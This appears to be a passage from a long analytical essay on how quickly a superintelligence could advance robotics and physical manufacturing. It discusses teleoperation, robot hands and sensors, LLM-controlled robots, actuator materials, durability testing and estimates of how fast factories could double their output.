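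However, a policy can improve without research speeding up. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of evidence. At the first level, a robot adapts during one task and then forgets. At the second, it keeps what it has learned. At the third, the AI changes the research process, for example by rewriting the training code, and uses the new process afterwards. The fourth requires proof that the new process teaches robots better than the old one when both have the same starting policy and resources.

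RoboArchitect's code and the weight edits are lasting improvements to particular robots, so they fit the second level. ENPIRE fits the third, because its agents rewrote their own training programs. It also provides tentative evidence of the fourth, because agents given notes from earlier work on inserting pins reached a high success rate when they moved on to fitting graphics cards into a computer. Showing that progress in control research compounds would require controlled evidence of this kind across many tasks.

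The strongest sceptical point is that somebody must check each improvement on real robots, and the results are noisy. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) found that repeating the same runs with unchanged weights reversed about a third of the outcomes. The paper's weight edit raised successes from 27 to 106 of 128 runs, far too large a gain to be noise, but smaller gains are easy to mistake for luck.

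Checking improvements takes more robot time just as robots become good enough to be useful. By a standard statistical calculation, researchers need about 90 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success rate from 50% to 70%. For an increase from 90% to 92%, they need about 3,200 with each. At two minutes per attempt, roughly SimEX's pace, one robot would need about six hours to confirm the larger gain and about nine days without a break to confirm the smaller one.

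Using more robots would shorten those nine days, but faster thinking wouldn't. A hundred robots that reset their own scenes could make the same comparison in a little over two hours.

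## Could a superintelligence make do with the robots that already exist?

A robot's body limits what control software can do with it. If existing bodies are good enough for most physical work, a superintelligence could skip much of the building and testing that takes six years in the 20-year example. Teleoperation gives some idea of how good they are, because it shows what existing robots can do when a person controls them.

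### The argument from teleoperation

A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's essay argues that a superintelligence could make do with existing robots. People can operate an unfamiliar teleoperated robot fairly well after hours of practice, and the reader says an AI that couldn't do substantially better would hardly count as the product of an intelligence explosion. By this argument, robotics should become no harder than teleoperation is now. The reader also questions the assumption that AI must first do research on robot algorithms, since it could pilot the machines directly.

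By this argument, a superintelligence could do at least what a person can do through the same robot. How much that is depends on the robot. The reader, who says they are not an expert, offers only an impression that teleoperated robots are more capable and affordable than people assume, and the memory of an old video of one cleaning a messy house.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives better examples. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. They have also built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, prostheses with two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch. Binder thinks robot hands are already better than split hooks and concludes that hardware is not holding automation back.

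Binder's examples show that skilled work is possible with crude hands, but we can learn little from them about speed or cost. He notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so even a slow, expensive machine was better than nothing. A split hook also gives its wearer more feedback than a robot gives most operators. The wearer pulls the cable with muscles, and human muscles and tendons sense stretch and tension, as Brooks explains in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*.

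### What people can and cannot do through a robot

Roboticists disagree about how capable a teleoperated robot is. Russ Tedrake of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that people who blame the hardware are making excuses, because a human brain can do so much with that same hardware. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at the robot company Robust.AI, is less impressed. In a list that Brooks quotes, he points out that operators usually feel no force at the robot's wrists, have no sense of touch, and can do little with the fingers except open and close them. Judging from videos, he guesses that they can place things to within 1 to 3 cm, which is precise enough for folding towels but not for plugging in a cable.

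Speed is another problem. The home robot NEO was slow even with a person steering it. Brooks describes an experiment that isolates the effect of touch. In Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. This was one person doing one task, and she could still feel the rest of her hand, so a robot without touch might do worse. But she did light the match, and a robot that worked around the clock at a quarter of human speed would do six hours of human work a day, not far short of a normal shift.

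Robots also move slowly to avoid applying too much force. Pulkit Agrawal, a robotics researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that a stiff, heavy arm that is slightly off course can do damage at speed, but that moving slowly eliminates the problem. This is partly why the Boston Dynamics humanoid Atlas grasps car parts so slowly, even though it moves gracefully when it touches only the floor.

Better software could recover some of that speed on existing robots. Many newer legged robots have motors in which current and force are closely proportional, so the motor can act as a force sensor. Most of the experts Quanta Magazine interviewed still expected all-purpose dexterity to need better hardware as well as better software, though none thought it would need a breakthrough such as artificial muscles.

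### Human hands and robot hands

The comparison that Inference Magazine quotes is very unfavourable to robots:

| | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors | 17 sensors in one hand, 94 in another |
| Load | About 20 kg for an average man | 4 kg for the Shadow hand, 9 kg for NASA's Robonaut 2 |

These robot figures are old, and the hardware has improved. ARIA (2026), a British government research funding agency, reports that the Shadow hand appeared at a June 2026 conference with an electronic skin, which the start-up Touchlab designed to fit many different robot hands. A gripper with this skin can hold ice without dropping it. ARIA still describes touch as a stubborn problem for robotics.

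Counting sensors also makes robots look worse than they are, because a robot can partly make up for missing touch with cameras in its palms or wrists. Binder notes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Engineers find it much harder to fit strength, sensitivity and many joints into something the size of a hand.

Making such a hand last is harder still. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. Most robots still use two parallel jaws or suction cups. A cleverer controller could make fingers last longer by gripping more gently, but it couldn't stop silicone skin from wearing out after a few thousand grasps.

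Brooks's main objection is that companies training humanoids on videos of human hands are collecting the wrong data. He argues that neural networks mastered speech and images only because engineers already had good ways to record and process sound and pictures. Nobody has comparable technology for recording, storing and playing back touch. A superintelligence would depend less on videos of hands, because it could also learn from physics and from its own practice. But it couldn't respond to an object slipping if none of the robot's sensors detected the slip.

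### GPT-6 Astra at the controls

Since September 2026, several research groups have tested the idea of an AI pilot by letting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control robots. Typically, the model receives camera images and the robot's current position, then chooses where each gripper should go next. Ordinary planning software works out the joint movements, the robot carries them out, and the cycle repeats with new images.

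The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compared Astra with other controllers on simulated robots:

| Task | Astra alone | Another controller |
|---|---|---|
| Picking, placing and stacking with one arm | 49 of 50 | 18 of 50 (π0.5) |
| Ten harder tasks with two arms | 13 of 50 | 24 of 50 (π0.5 with Astra correcting it) |
| Moving a cylinder within one hand | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 (trained for this task) |
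| Walking through an obstacle course | 0 of 5 | 1 of 1 (trained to plan walking) |

Astra had no training on the robots in the first group of tasks, but it did far better there than the specialist models. In the other three rows, a different controller did better than Astra with the same simulated body, so the body can't explain most of Astra's failures.

In the clearest example, a robot hand had to keep a block turning. Neither Astra nor a controller trained for the task dropped the block in any of five runs, but the trained controller kept it close to the target angle 63.5% of the time and Astra only 4.4%. Turning the block required some fingers to let go and move while others supported it, and Astra mostly held on. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the trained controller received different sensor data and acted more often.

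Tests on real robots gave similarly uneven results. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests of Astra on eight robot set-ups, without demonstrations. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects, but one arm folded cloth in only two of four trials, and all 11 attempts to insert a plug, across three different set-ups, failed. To find out whether the arms could have inserted the plug, a skilled person would have to try it by controlling the same arms and watching through the same cameras.

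Astra sometimes found a way around a robot's limitations. When one arm had to put a flower in a vase, its wrist camera showed only the stem. Astra moved the other arm until that arm's camera showed the mouth of the vase, and then inserted the flower. Human operators rarely demonstrate this because they watch the scene with their own eyes. In another test, Astra failed all three grasps with a pair of jointed hands. The hands succeeded in all three after a person supplied suitable finger positions, so they were capable of the grasp but Astra didn't know how to form it.

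Changes to the software around the model can also help a great deal. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) raised Astra's score on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100 without changing the model or the robot's body. They let the model remember every image from the current attempt and stopped each movement after at most 0.8 seconds so it could look again. They also gave it depth estimates and let it calculate positions with code. Adding depth images cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 across 42 attempts. A separate program could estimate depth from ordinary camera images, so this gain did not require a new sensor.

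Touch sensors helped too, but the benefit depended on how Astra received the readings. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five simulated tasks, including insertion. Astra succeeded in 14% of trials with cameras alone, 30% when it also received the touch data as pictures, and 50% when it received the forces as numbers in text. This supports Brooks on the value of touch. It also suggests that a superintelligence could get more out of fairly crude sensors than present models do.

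### The problem of reaction time

A robot may have to react within a fraction of a second, because an object that slips from its gripper falls about 5 cm in a tenth of a second. In the Galbot Team's final walking test, Astra took an average of nearly 40 seconds to answer each request, and it needed 250 answers for 30 seconds of movement. The simulator paused the physics during these waits, which totaled more than two and three-quarter hours. Astra would have to be over 300 times faster to control the robot in real time. The trained planner took about 0.08 seconds to plan each movement.

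A robot that thinks slowly can act too late, because the objects around it keep changing. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a simulated kitchen in which time kept running while Astra thought. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but by the time it did so, about 90 seconds later, the egg had charred. On a real humanoid robot, Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single handling task took over an hour.

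Long runs also strain the hardware, so repeated attempts can make up for poor touch only until something overheats or breaks. While one robot hand was repeatedly trying to grasp, its finger joints stalled under load and it reached 62 °C, the limit Astra had set for stopping. On another robot, an overheating torso ended both attempts to collect flowers.

The usual solution is to divide the work between a slow model and a fast controller. On the real humanoid, Astra chose where to walk while the manufacturer's software moved the legs, and all three walking trials succeeded. In the Galbot Team's two-armed tests, π0.5 supplied about 86% of the movement steps, and Astra corrected or replaced the rest.

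A superintelligence could write and train such fast controllers itself, then run them on the robot's own computer. It would probably still need to do some algorithm research, but that research might not require new hardware. Reaction time is therefore a serious problem for a model like Astra, but a much weaker reason to think a superintelligence would need new robots.

### Are minds or bodies the tighter limit?

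In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about which matters more. Their debate is about when AI systems could sustain themselves without people, and their timetables differ by decades. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks humanoids are not very useful now mainly because they have poor brains, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars.

The car comparison supports her argument less than it seems to. People had driven cars for a century before computers did, so everyone knew that a good enough driver could make a car useful. Nobody has comparable evidence that a good enough operator could make a humanoid robot do most manual jobs at an acceptable speed.

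Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, thinks robots' bodies are the bigger obstacle because their hands can't match the touch and fine control of human hands, and because robots use too much energy and break down too often. He compares a prototype, which runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days, with a human body, which can work for decades. A cut finger also heals, which no ordinary machine part can do.

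Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots seemed to work well six years before the interview, and the company has grown since, but they are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of reliability problems, the human labour needed for maintenance, and thin profits. A superintelligence could help with the engineering, but someone or something would still have to do physical maintenance, such as replacing worn wheels.

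The 2026 experiments mostly support Cotra's explanation of why robots fail now, since the same body often succeeded with a different controller, better software or a few extra instructions. They also support Lee's concern about endurance, because motors overheated within single sessions. The limit may therefore shift from robots' intelligence to their bodies once a superintelligence controls them. Existing arms and wheeled robots could then do far more work with rigid objects, but work that needs sensitive, durable fingers would still depend on better hardware.

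### Changing the work to suit the robot

Robots could avoid much of that delicate work if people or other machines changed the task. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most jobs if people adapted equipment for them, for example by putting bigger knobs on machines. Binder argues that production requires dexterity today because people designed it for workers with hands. A robot with a drill bolted to its arm doesn't need fingers to hold it.

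Warehouses already work this way to some extent. Brooks notes that soft shipping packages have developed alongside suction-cup grippers, which makes the packages easier for robots to pick up. This example is one of the best replies to his own objection, because the change made a human-like hand unnecessary for a very common job.

But redesign is physical work too. Someone has to make and install the new knobs, packages and fixtures, and the robots that need them are poorly suited to that work. A new factory can include them from the start, but an old building can't, and Lee points to jobs such as replacing cables on telephone poles and connecting them in crawl spaces. He expects specialised robots to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. If so, a superintelligence with existing robots would still need many human helpers in many places.

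### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would compare the same job done by hand, by a skilled person operating a robot, and by an AI operating the same robot. Suppose these took 2, 10 and 60 minutes. The robot and its controls would account for the fivefold gap between the first two times, and the AI would account for the sixfold gap between the last two.

Poor controls could still make the robot's body look worse than it is. According to Brooks, Agrawal's group at MIT has built a device that would reduce this problem. It fixes a robot hand about 10 cm from the operator's, so the two move together and the operator feels the forces on the robot's joints. Testers would also have to run the test for months and count repairs, because a robot that matched a person for an hour could still break down too often to be a useful worker.

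Cotra would like to see a graph of how quickly robot hands are improving, and she asks whether $100 million could buy a great one. If it could, then today's hands are poor because better ones aren't yet profitable, and a sudden supply of capable AI operators would make them profitable. Lee's case would be much stronger if nobody could build a great hand at any price.

Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. He would take a rapid rise in numbers, even of mediocre robots, as a sign that he was wrong. Shipments are already rising steeply, but many humanoids have gone to researchers and data collectors. Repeat orders from factories would therefore be much better evidence than total shipments that existing bodies are good enough.

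## Can better materials, motors and sensors be invented mostly by computer?

If existing robot hands are not good enough for delicate work, a superintelligence would have to invent better parts. Software can already propose new materials and motors much faster than anyone can make them. How much time that saves depends on why today's parts fall short and on what it takes to turn a proposal into a part that lasts for years.

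### What limits today's parts

An electric motor works best when it spins fast with little torque, or turning force, but robots need high torque at low speed to lift heavy things. Most robots therefore have a gearbox between each motor and its joint, which trades speed for torque. techUK's *Robot Actuators* (2025) describes the drawbacks. Gearboxes add cost, weight and inertia, and they make it hard for an outside force to push the joint back, so collisions do more damage. Gears also have some play, which makes movements less accurate and gets worse as the teeth wear.

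Computers are already good at improving motors and gearboxes. *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026) describes a search for the best combination of the two for a jumping robot. The researchers built the winning design, which in simulation had a rated torque of 37.4 newton-metres per kilogram, about 68% more than a commercial actuator that robot makers use in arms and legs. This large improvement in the actuator made the simulated robot jump only about 8% higher.

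Heat is often a tighter limit than strength. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, while the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. A joint can therefore produce far more torque for a moment than it can sustain. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) proposes measuring the two separately, with bursts of under half a second for the peak. *RAIPAL* (2026), which describes a humanoid arm, calculates how much heat a joint can shed continuously:

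P = (T_max − T_amb) / R

T_max is the highest safe temperature, T_amb is the temperature of the surroundings, and R is how many degrees the joint warms for each watt of heat. With invented values of 100 °C, 20 °C and 2 °C per watt, the joint can shed 40 watts. Better cooling that halved R would double that to 80 watts but raise the sustained torque by only about 41%.

Heat does not have to keep robot arms below human level. The robot in *RAIPAL* moved a 5 kg disc with each arm for 25 minutes without a break, and its heat limits largely matched or exceeded human endurance at every joint. Fingers have less room for motors and cooling. The Honda hand in *MULTI-FINGERED HAND* can exert a maximum fingertip force of 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg, for up to 150 seconds.

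The same hand has 288 touch-sensing channels, plus a force sensor in each fingertip. That is more than the robot hands in Inference Magazine's comparison, but under 2% of the number of touch receptors in a human hand. Some sensors are already quite precise. *FORTE* (2025) describes soft fingers with internal air channels that measure forces of up to 8 newtons to within 0.19 newtons and take 2,000 readings a second. A robot using them grasped fragile, slippery and soft objects in 91.9% of 310 trials.

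Sensors that are both sensitive and tough are harder to make. In ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026), Zaki Hussein, founder of the sensor company Touchlab, explains that a rigid surface can distort the force being measured, so the sensor must be soft, but it must also survive repeated contact.

### A century of slow improvement

Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, collected performance records from the late 19th century to the early 21st. The doubling times below follow from their yearly rates:

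| Measure | Yearly improvement | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motor power per kilogram | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Battery energy per kilogram | 2.8% | 25 years |
| Information storage density | 20.8% | 3.7 years |
| Calculations per second | 36.8% | 2.2 years |

The best batteries in one dataset stored 190 watt-hours per kilogram. Cost can improve faster than performance. After lithium-ion cells went on sale in the 1990s, their real price fell by about 13% a year.

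At the rate of motor improvement in the table, a 68% gain would take about 20 years. That comparison overstates the computer search's achievement, because the search's 68% gain was in torque instead of power, and was measured against one commercial product, not the best motor anyone could build. Still, the result suggests that better design could improve existing motors somewhat without new materials.

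Koh and Magee give two reasons why energy technology improves more slowly than information technology. Devices that convert energy always lose some of it, and no amount of intelligence can change that. Information technology also divides more easily into modules that separate teams can improve independently. A superintelligence might reduce the second disadvantage, since it could consider a motor's magnets, windings and cooling together.

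Their records contain no sudden jumps, even when one technology replaced another. Optimists can reply that progress was steady because human effort was steady, and that at ten times the pace, battery energy would double about every two and a half years. Still, a promising new technology can take a long time to become useful. Capacitors, which store energy as separated electric charge, improved by 14.8% a year and still held only about a hundredth as much energy per kilogram as the best batteries. If both kept improving at their past rates, capacitors would need about 40 more years to catch up.

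### From a predicted material to a working muscle

Artificial muscles are the most ambitious replacement for motors and gearboxes. One type, the HASEL actuator, is a soft pouch of liquid with flexible electrodes on its outer surfaces. A voltage pulls the electrodes together, which squeezes the liquid and changes the pouch's shape. The pull on each unit of area is roughly proportional to

ε × E²

where ε measures how strongly the material between the electrodes responds to an electric field, and E is the strength of the field. A film that could withstand twice the field would therefore allow four times the pull.

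In ARIA's *New material systems for HASEL actuators* (2025), Nick Kellaris of the manufacturer Artimus Robotics says the company has mostly used films that other firms developed for capacitors, and that tailored materials could perform much better. Suppose an AI designs such a film:

| Step | What computation shortens | What needs a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the structure | Screening thousands of polymers for ε and stiffness | Measurements to train and check the models |
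| Make the film | Choosing ingredients and temperatures | Finding out whether the recipe works |
| Measure it | Choosing tests and interpreting results | Stretching the film and raising the voltage until it fails |
| Build a muscle | Choosing the pouch's shape and simulating its movement | Adding electrodes, filling and sealing the pouch |
| Establish its fatigue life | Predicting where cracks will start | Running the muscle until it fails |

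The third step can cancel the gains from the first, because a calculation usually describes a perfect material, while a real film fails at its weakest spot, such as a pinhole or a speck of dust. The AI may then have to improve the manufacturing process instead of the polymer, and the film has to go through the laboratory again.

Some of the delay, however, is a software problem. The University of Bristol team that works with Artimus found that turning a finger design into a simulation-ready model took longer than expected, because people had to convert files and adjust settings by hand. An AI could remove most of that work. It could do less to speed up the slow manufacturing steps that ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on* also mentions, because someone would have to build and test new equipment.

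### What automated laboratories have achieved

In 2023, Google DeepMind used GNoME, a neural network that predicts which crystals would be stable, to propose 2.2 million new ones, with about 380,000 rated as the most stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri later examined the results and found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Even a stable material may not be tough, cheap or easy to shape.

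A-Lab, a robotic laboratory designed to make predicted materials, mixed and heated powders, then identified the products from the way they scattered X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Other scientists questioned whether the compounds had been correctly identified and whether they were new. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray data by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the laboratory's prediction system, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

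The corrected result, about two confirmed compounds a day, is still impressive as automation. At that pace, one laboratory would need nearly 500 years to make all 380,000 of GNoME's stable candidates, and 100 laboratories would need about five years. Adding laboratories helps because the compounds can be made in parallel.

Newer systems choose their experiments more intelligently. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), AI agents studied how to grow thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. In 18 experiments, they produced highly crystalline films and found that crystallisation depended on an abrupt temperature threshold, with the best growth between 650 and 690 °C. Automated laboratories usually just search for the best sample, but this one also produced an explanation that people could read and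 test. Such explanations could reduce the number of experiments needed on related materials.

*Materials Informatics* (2026), a review, describes another system that maps the conditions under which each form of a material exists, comparing theory with measurements as it goes. Language-model agents have also begun working on battery materials that react with air, as in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026).

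These results mostly concern the early steps in the table above. A-Lab made powders and the 2026 agents grew films of a known compound, so neither result shows how quickly an automated laboratory could produce a durable tendon or gear. A superintelligence could probably automate the later steps too, but it would need different machines to mould parts, assemble them and test them until they wear out.

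### ARIA's list of wanted inventions

ARIA is paying for many of the parts that better robots would need. Read, who directs the programme, writes in *Robot Dexterity* (2024) that she expects AI to have a limited effect on dexterity without comparable progress in hardware. She wants robots whose bodies handle some of the control physically, as when a soft fingertip moulds itself to an object without any calculation. The programme aims to transform robot manipulation within five years.

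ARIA's *Robot Dexterity* page puts the programme's budget at £94 million, and ARIA lists 26 funded teams. One of them, which was developing air-powered muscles, has closed. Several others use computers to design or simulate robot hands. One simulation company, Vsim, says its platform cut the time needed to train a robot on a task from hours to minutes.

Electronic skins are the closest to practical use. According to ARIA, Touchlab's skin kept working at the June conference while different people demonstrated it repeatedly in a busy hall. Hussein says that in the melting-ice experiment, useful slip detection did not seem to require the most elaborate hardware or very fast sampling. A sensor from the University of Cambridge measures force in all three directions, which helps a robot tell pressing from sliding. Rich Walker of Shadow Robot, which makes the hand in Touchlab's demonstration, suggests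 measuring progress with a more everyday task, such as reliably unscrewing lids from many different bottles.

Artificial muscles have improved quickly. According to ARIA, Artimus reported ten times as much force for a given weight after a year in the programme. Acome's *Artificial muscle actuators for the next generation of robotics* gives the company's figures as more than 300 watts per kilogram and a response time below 10 milliseconds. Outside the programme, *Electrofluidic fiber muscles* (Afsar and colleagues, 2026) reports 2 mm fibres that shorten by 20% and deliver 50 watts per kilogram, about the same as human muscle, but take 0.3 seconds to respond. HASEL muscles produce almost no heat and use very little energy to hold a position, so they could avoid one of the main limits of electric motors.

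Human researchers achieved a tenfold gain in a year, far above the historical rate for motors. This is good evidence that a young technology can advance very quickly. But early gains are often the easiest, and a device that produces more force will not necessarily last long.

Magnetic gears could remove a source of wear because they transmit force through magnetic fields instead of touching teeth. Wavedrives, another of the funded companies, uses this approach. techUK reports that the company is trying to make its device small enough for a hand while keeping its power and efficiency.

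ARIA has added funding to turn these components into complete systems that work outside the laboratory, and is seeking a partner to help. Hussein says this takes time because even a good sensor and a good hand need mechanical design, electronics, calibration, software and testing before they work together.

### Five years of use in 91 days

A joint that moves once every two seconds makes about 79 million movements in five years. Testing that many movements at ten a second takes about 91 days. If the joint breaks on day 80 and engineers change its material, they have to restart the test.

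Testing more copies at once does not shorten a durability test. A hundred joints running for one day would complete 86 million movements between them, but each would have reached only about 1% of its intended life. Cracks and worn surfaces that appear in year four would not have formed yet.

Testing more copies of a part can make up for a shorter test only if engineers know how the risk of failure changes with age. By a standard calculation, they need 22 joints to finish the 91-day test without a failure to be 90% confident that at least 90% of such joints will last five years. If the risk stayed constant, testing 219 joints for nine days without a failure would give the same confidence. If the risk rose with the square of age, as it might for a part that wears out, engineers would need to test nearly 22,000 joints for those nine days.

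Today's robot hands are far from needing the full test. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) reports that the cables of a low-cost hand survived more than 400,000 open-close cycles in a test lasting over 90 hours. Honda reports 450,000 cycles, 24,000 of them while lifting 5 kg. A joint that moved once every two seconds would reach 450,000 movements in about ten days.

Factory users report similar limits. In Yicai's *人形机器人的寿命短板* (2026), Dong Qinpeng of the warehouse robot company Geek+ says leading manufacturers' simpler hands last 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a hand may fail after about a month. Another company told the newspaper that some hands broke after lifting about 5 kg around 50 times. The supplier called this an isolated case and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load.

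More complex hands do no better. Zhang Zhengtao, chairman of a Chinese hand maker, says in National Business Daily's *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月* (2026) that hands with many joints and touch sensors last from a few weeks to two or three months in continuous industrial work. They cost from over 100,000 yuan to several hundred thousand. Prices are falling as Chinese suppliers compete, but *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reports that developers have yet to show that these hands can work reliably at a competitive cost.

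### How to shorten the wait

Engineers can often shorten a test by putting a part under a heavier load, if they know how load affects wear. The life of a ball bearing, for example, falls roughly with the cube of its load, so doubling the load would cut a 91-day test of five years' use to about 11 days. But the wrong rule would make the test misleading. If the life of a new material fell only with the square of the load, those 11 days would represent two and a half years of use instead of five.

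A harsher test can also cause a failure that normal use would not. Rapid movement may overheat a seal, for example, while a short test can miss a lubricant drying out over several years. Inference Magazine similarly considers simulation an imperfect substitute for a month of intense use when testing electronic skins.

A superintelligence could build much better models of wear, but it would need data. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) ranks durability in industrial use first among the field's open problems and calls for standard endurance tests and records of failures at work. Even basic figures are hard to compare. Abuelsamen found that nine hands had published payloads but no two manufacturers had measured them the same way. Better records would be fairly cheap to collect.

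Robots can also monitor their own wear. A change in motor current or cable tension may reveal damage before a finger breaks, and the control software could then shift work to other fingers. That would let companies start using a robotic hand before they knew exactly how long it would last.

Replacing parts early saves even more time. If a warehouse changed a robot's hands every month, the manufacturer would need evidence for about 300,000 grasps, which would take a little over eight hours to collect at ten grasps a second. Zhang's company has announced a hand whose cables a worker can replace in three minutes at almost no cost, and the Aero Hand's owners can print new structural parts themselves. Replacing complete hands is less attractive. The company whose hands broke after 50 lifts told Yicai that changing hands repeatedly in a factory was unacceptable. Manufacturers would also have to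 make 120 hands over five years for each two-handed robot that needed new ones every month.

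## How fast could improved robots be manufactured?

Once engineers have a better robot hand or motor, someone has to build factories to mass-produce it. Optimists think this step could become very fast, because capable robots could build the factories, and each new factory would make more robots to build the next.

### Robots that build robot factories

Forethought describes an array of machines spread over many factories, some of which make parts for the machines that make other parts. Only the whole array can reproduce itself, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Industry already has most of this loop, since machine tools make machine tools, but factories can't manufacture the labour they need.

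Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to begin by directing human workers. An AI system might watch and advise workers who wear cameras and microphones, then use the recordings to find better ways to run the plant. They estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold, rounding down from 12, the product of three factors: 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run firms, and 2 from a larger manual workforce as AI takes over office jobs.

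These factors look generous, because in the studies cited for them, only the very best workers are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as their firm's average. Doubling a factory's workforce can double its output only if it has idle machines or empty shifts. But even doubling output would matter, because people will staff the factories that make the first large batches of robots.

Once robots are good enough, they replace human workers, and fully autonomous factories begin to multiply. Many of these robots would be humanoid at first because most equipment suits human bodies, but later factories could use more efficient shapes. Davidson and Hadshar expect nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things, to come much later. Small things can reproduce quickly, and fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling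 in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* Nobody has built such machines, so the early years depend on ordinary factories.

### Two estimates of the doubling time

Forethought's main estimate treats American manufacturing as a machine for making more manufacturing equipment. Its doubling time is

T = K / V

where K is the value of its factories and machines, and V is the value they add each year, meaning the value of their products minus the cost of the materials and services they buy. The note gives K as $5.4 billion and V as $2.6 billion, which is far too little for American industry. The official figures are in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added* (2025) puts manufacturing's value added at $2.68 trillion in 2022. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes government data, puts manufacturers'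 fixed assets at $5.46 trillion. The mistake cancels out, and the answer is still about two years.

In that calculation, the new equipment produces nothing until the whole second set is finished. If each machine started producing as soon as it was built, capital would grow at V/K, or 49% a year compounded continuously, and would double in ln 2 / 0.49 = 1.4 years. Some output also has to replace worn-out equipment. If 8% of the capital wore out each year, for example, doubling would take about 1.7 years.

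Davidson and Hadshar think two years is slightly too fast for today's factories, but that AI management could cut the time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

They also estimate how quickly a robot could pay for its own construction, though they put less weight on this method. For humanoids that cost the same as today's and match the most productive human workers, it suggests a doubling time of about five months. They raise that to between one and two years, partly because expansion would require new factories as well as new robots. They then lower it to a year or less, because part of a robot's current cost pays for human thinking that AI could do cheaply.

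In Binder's simpler payback calculation, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At a quarter of human speed, it would still take only 24 weeks. But the owner can't turn those earnings into a second robot unless a factory has the capacity to make it. Factories, mines and power stations take much longer to pay for themselves, so the whole economy in Binder's model takes about a year to double.

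Forethought's main text also gives a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix with the calculations suggests "a few years". The longer estimate is more plausible for the initial doubling time, because the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every two years when demand was high.

### Counting what every industry needs

Manufacturing can't double on its own, because it buys ore, electricity and transport from other industries. Binder accounts for this with input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one uses. In 1945, Leontief used tables like these to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

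Binder combines the 2017 tables with a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow. If an economy reinvests everything, its output must cover three uses:

x = A x + W x + g C x

Here x lists the output of every industry. A gives the materials and services each industry uses up, W gives the equipment it must replace, and C gives the equipment and buildings it needs per dollar of yearly output. The calculation finds the highest growth rate, g, that all industries can sustain together.

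As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a single industry uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of equipment for each dollar of annual output, and needs a factory worth 90 cents to produce it. The remaining 45 cents can pay for half of another such factory each year, so g is 0.5 and output doubles in about 1.4 years.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would have no workers. Binder assumes that robots and computers can supply those workers but that no other technology improves. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), the technical version of his argument, gives these doubling times, some of them converted here from growth rates:

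| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Robots and computing cost nothing | 1.1 years |
| Robots cost $30,000 each | 1.2 years |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | Just over 2 years |
| $30,000 robots, with factories running at emergency rates | 0.9 years |
| The same, with costlier mining and construction delays | 1.2 years |

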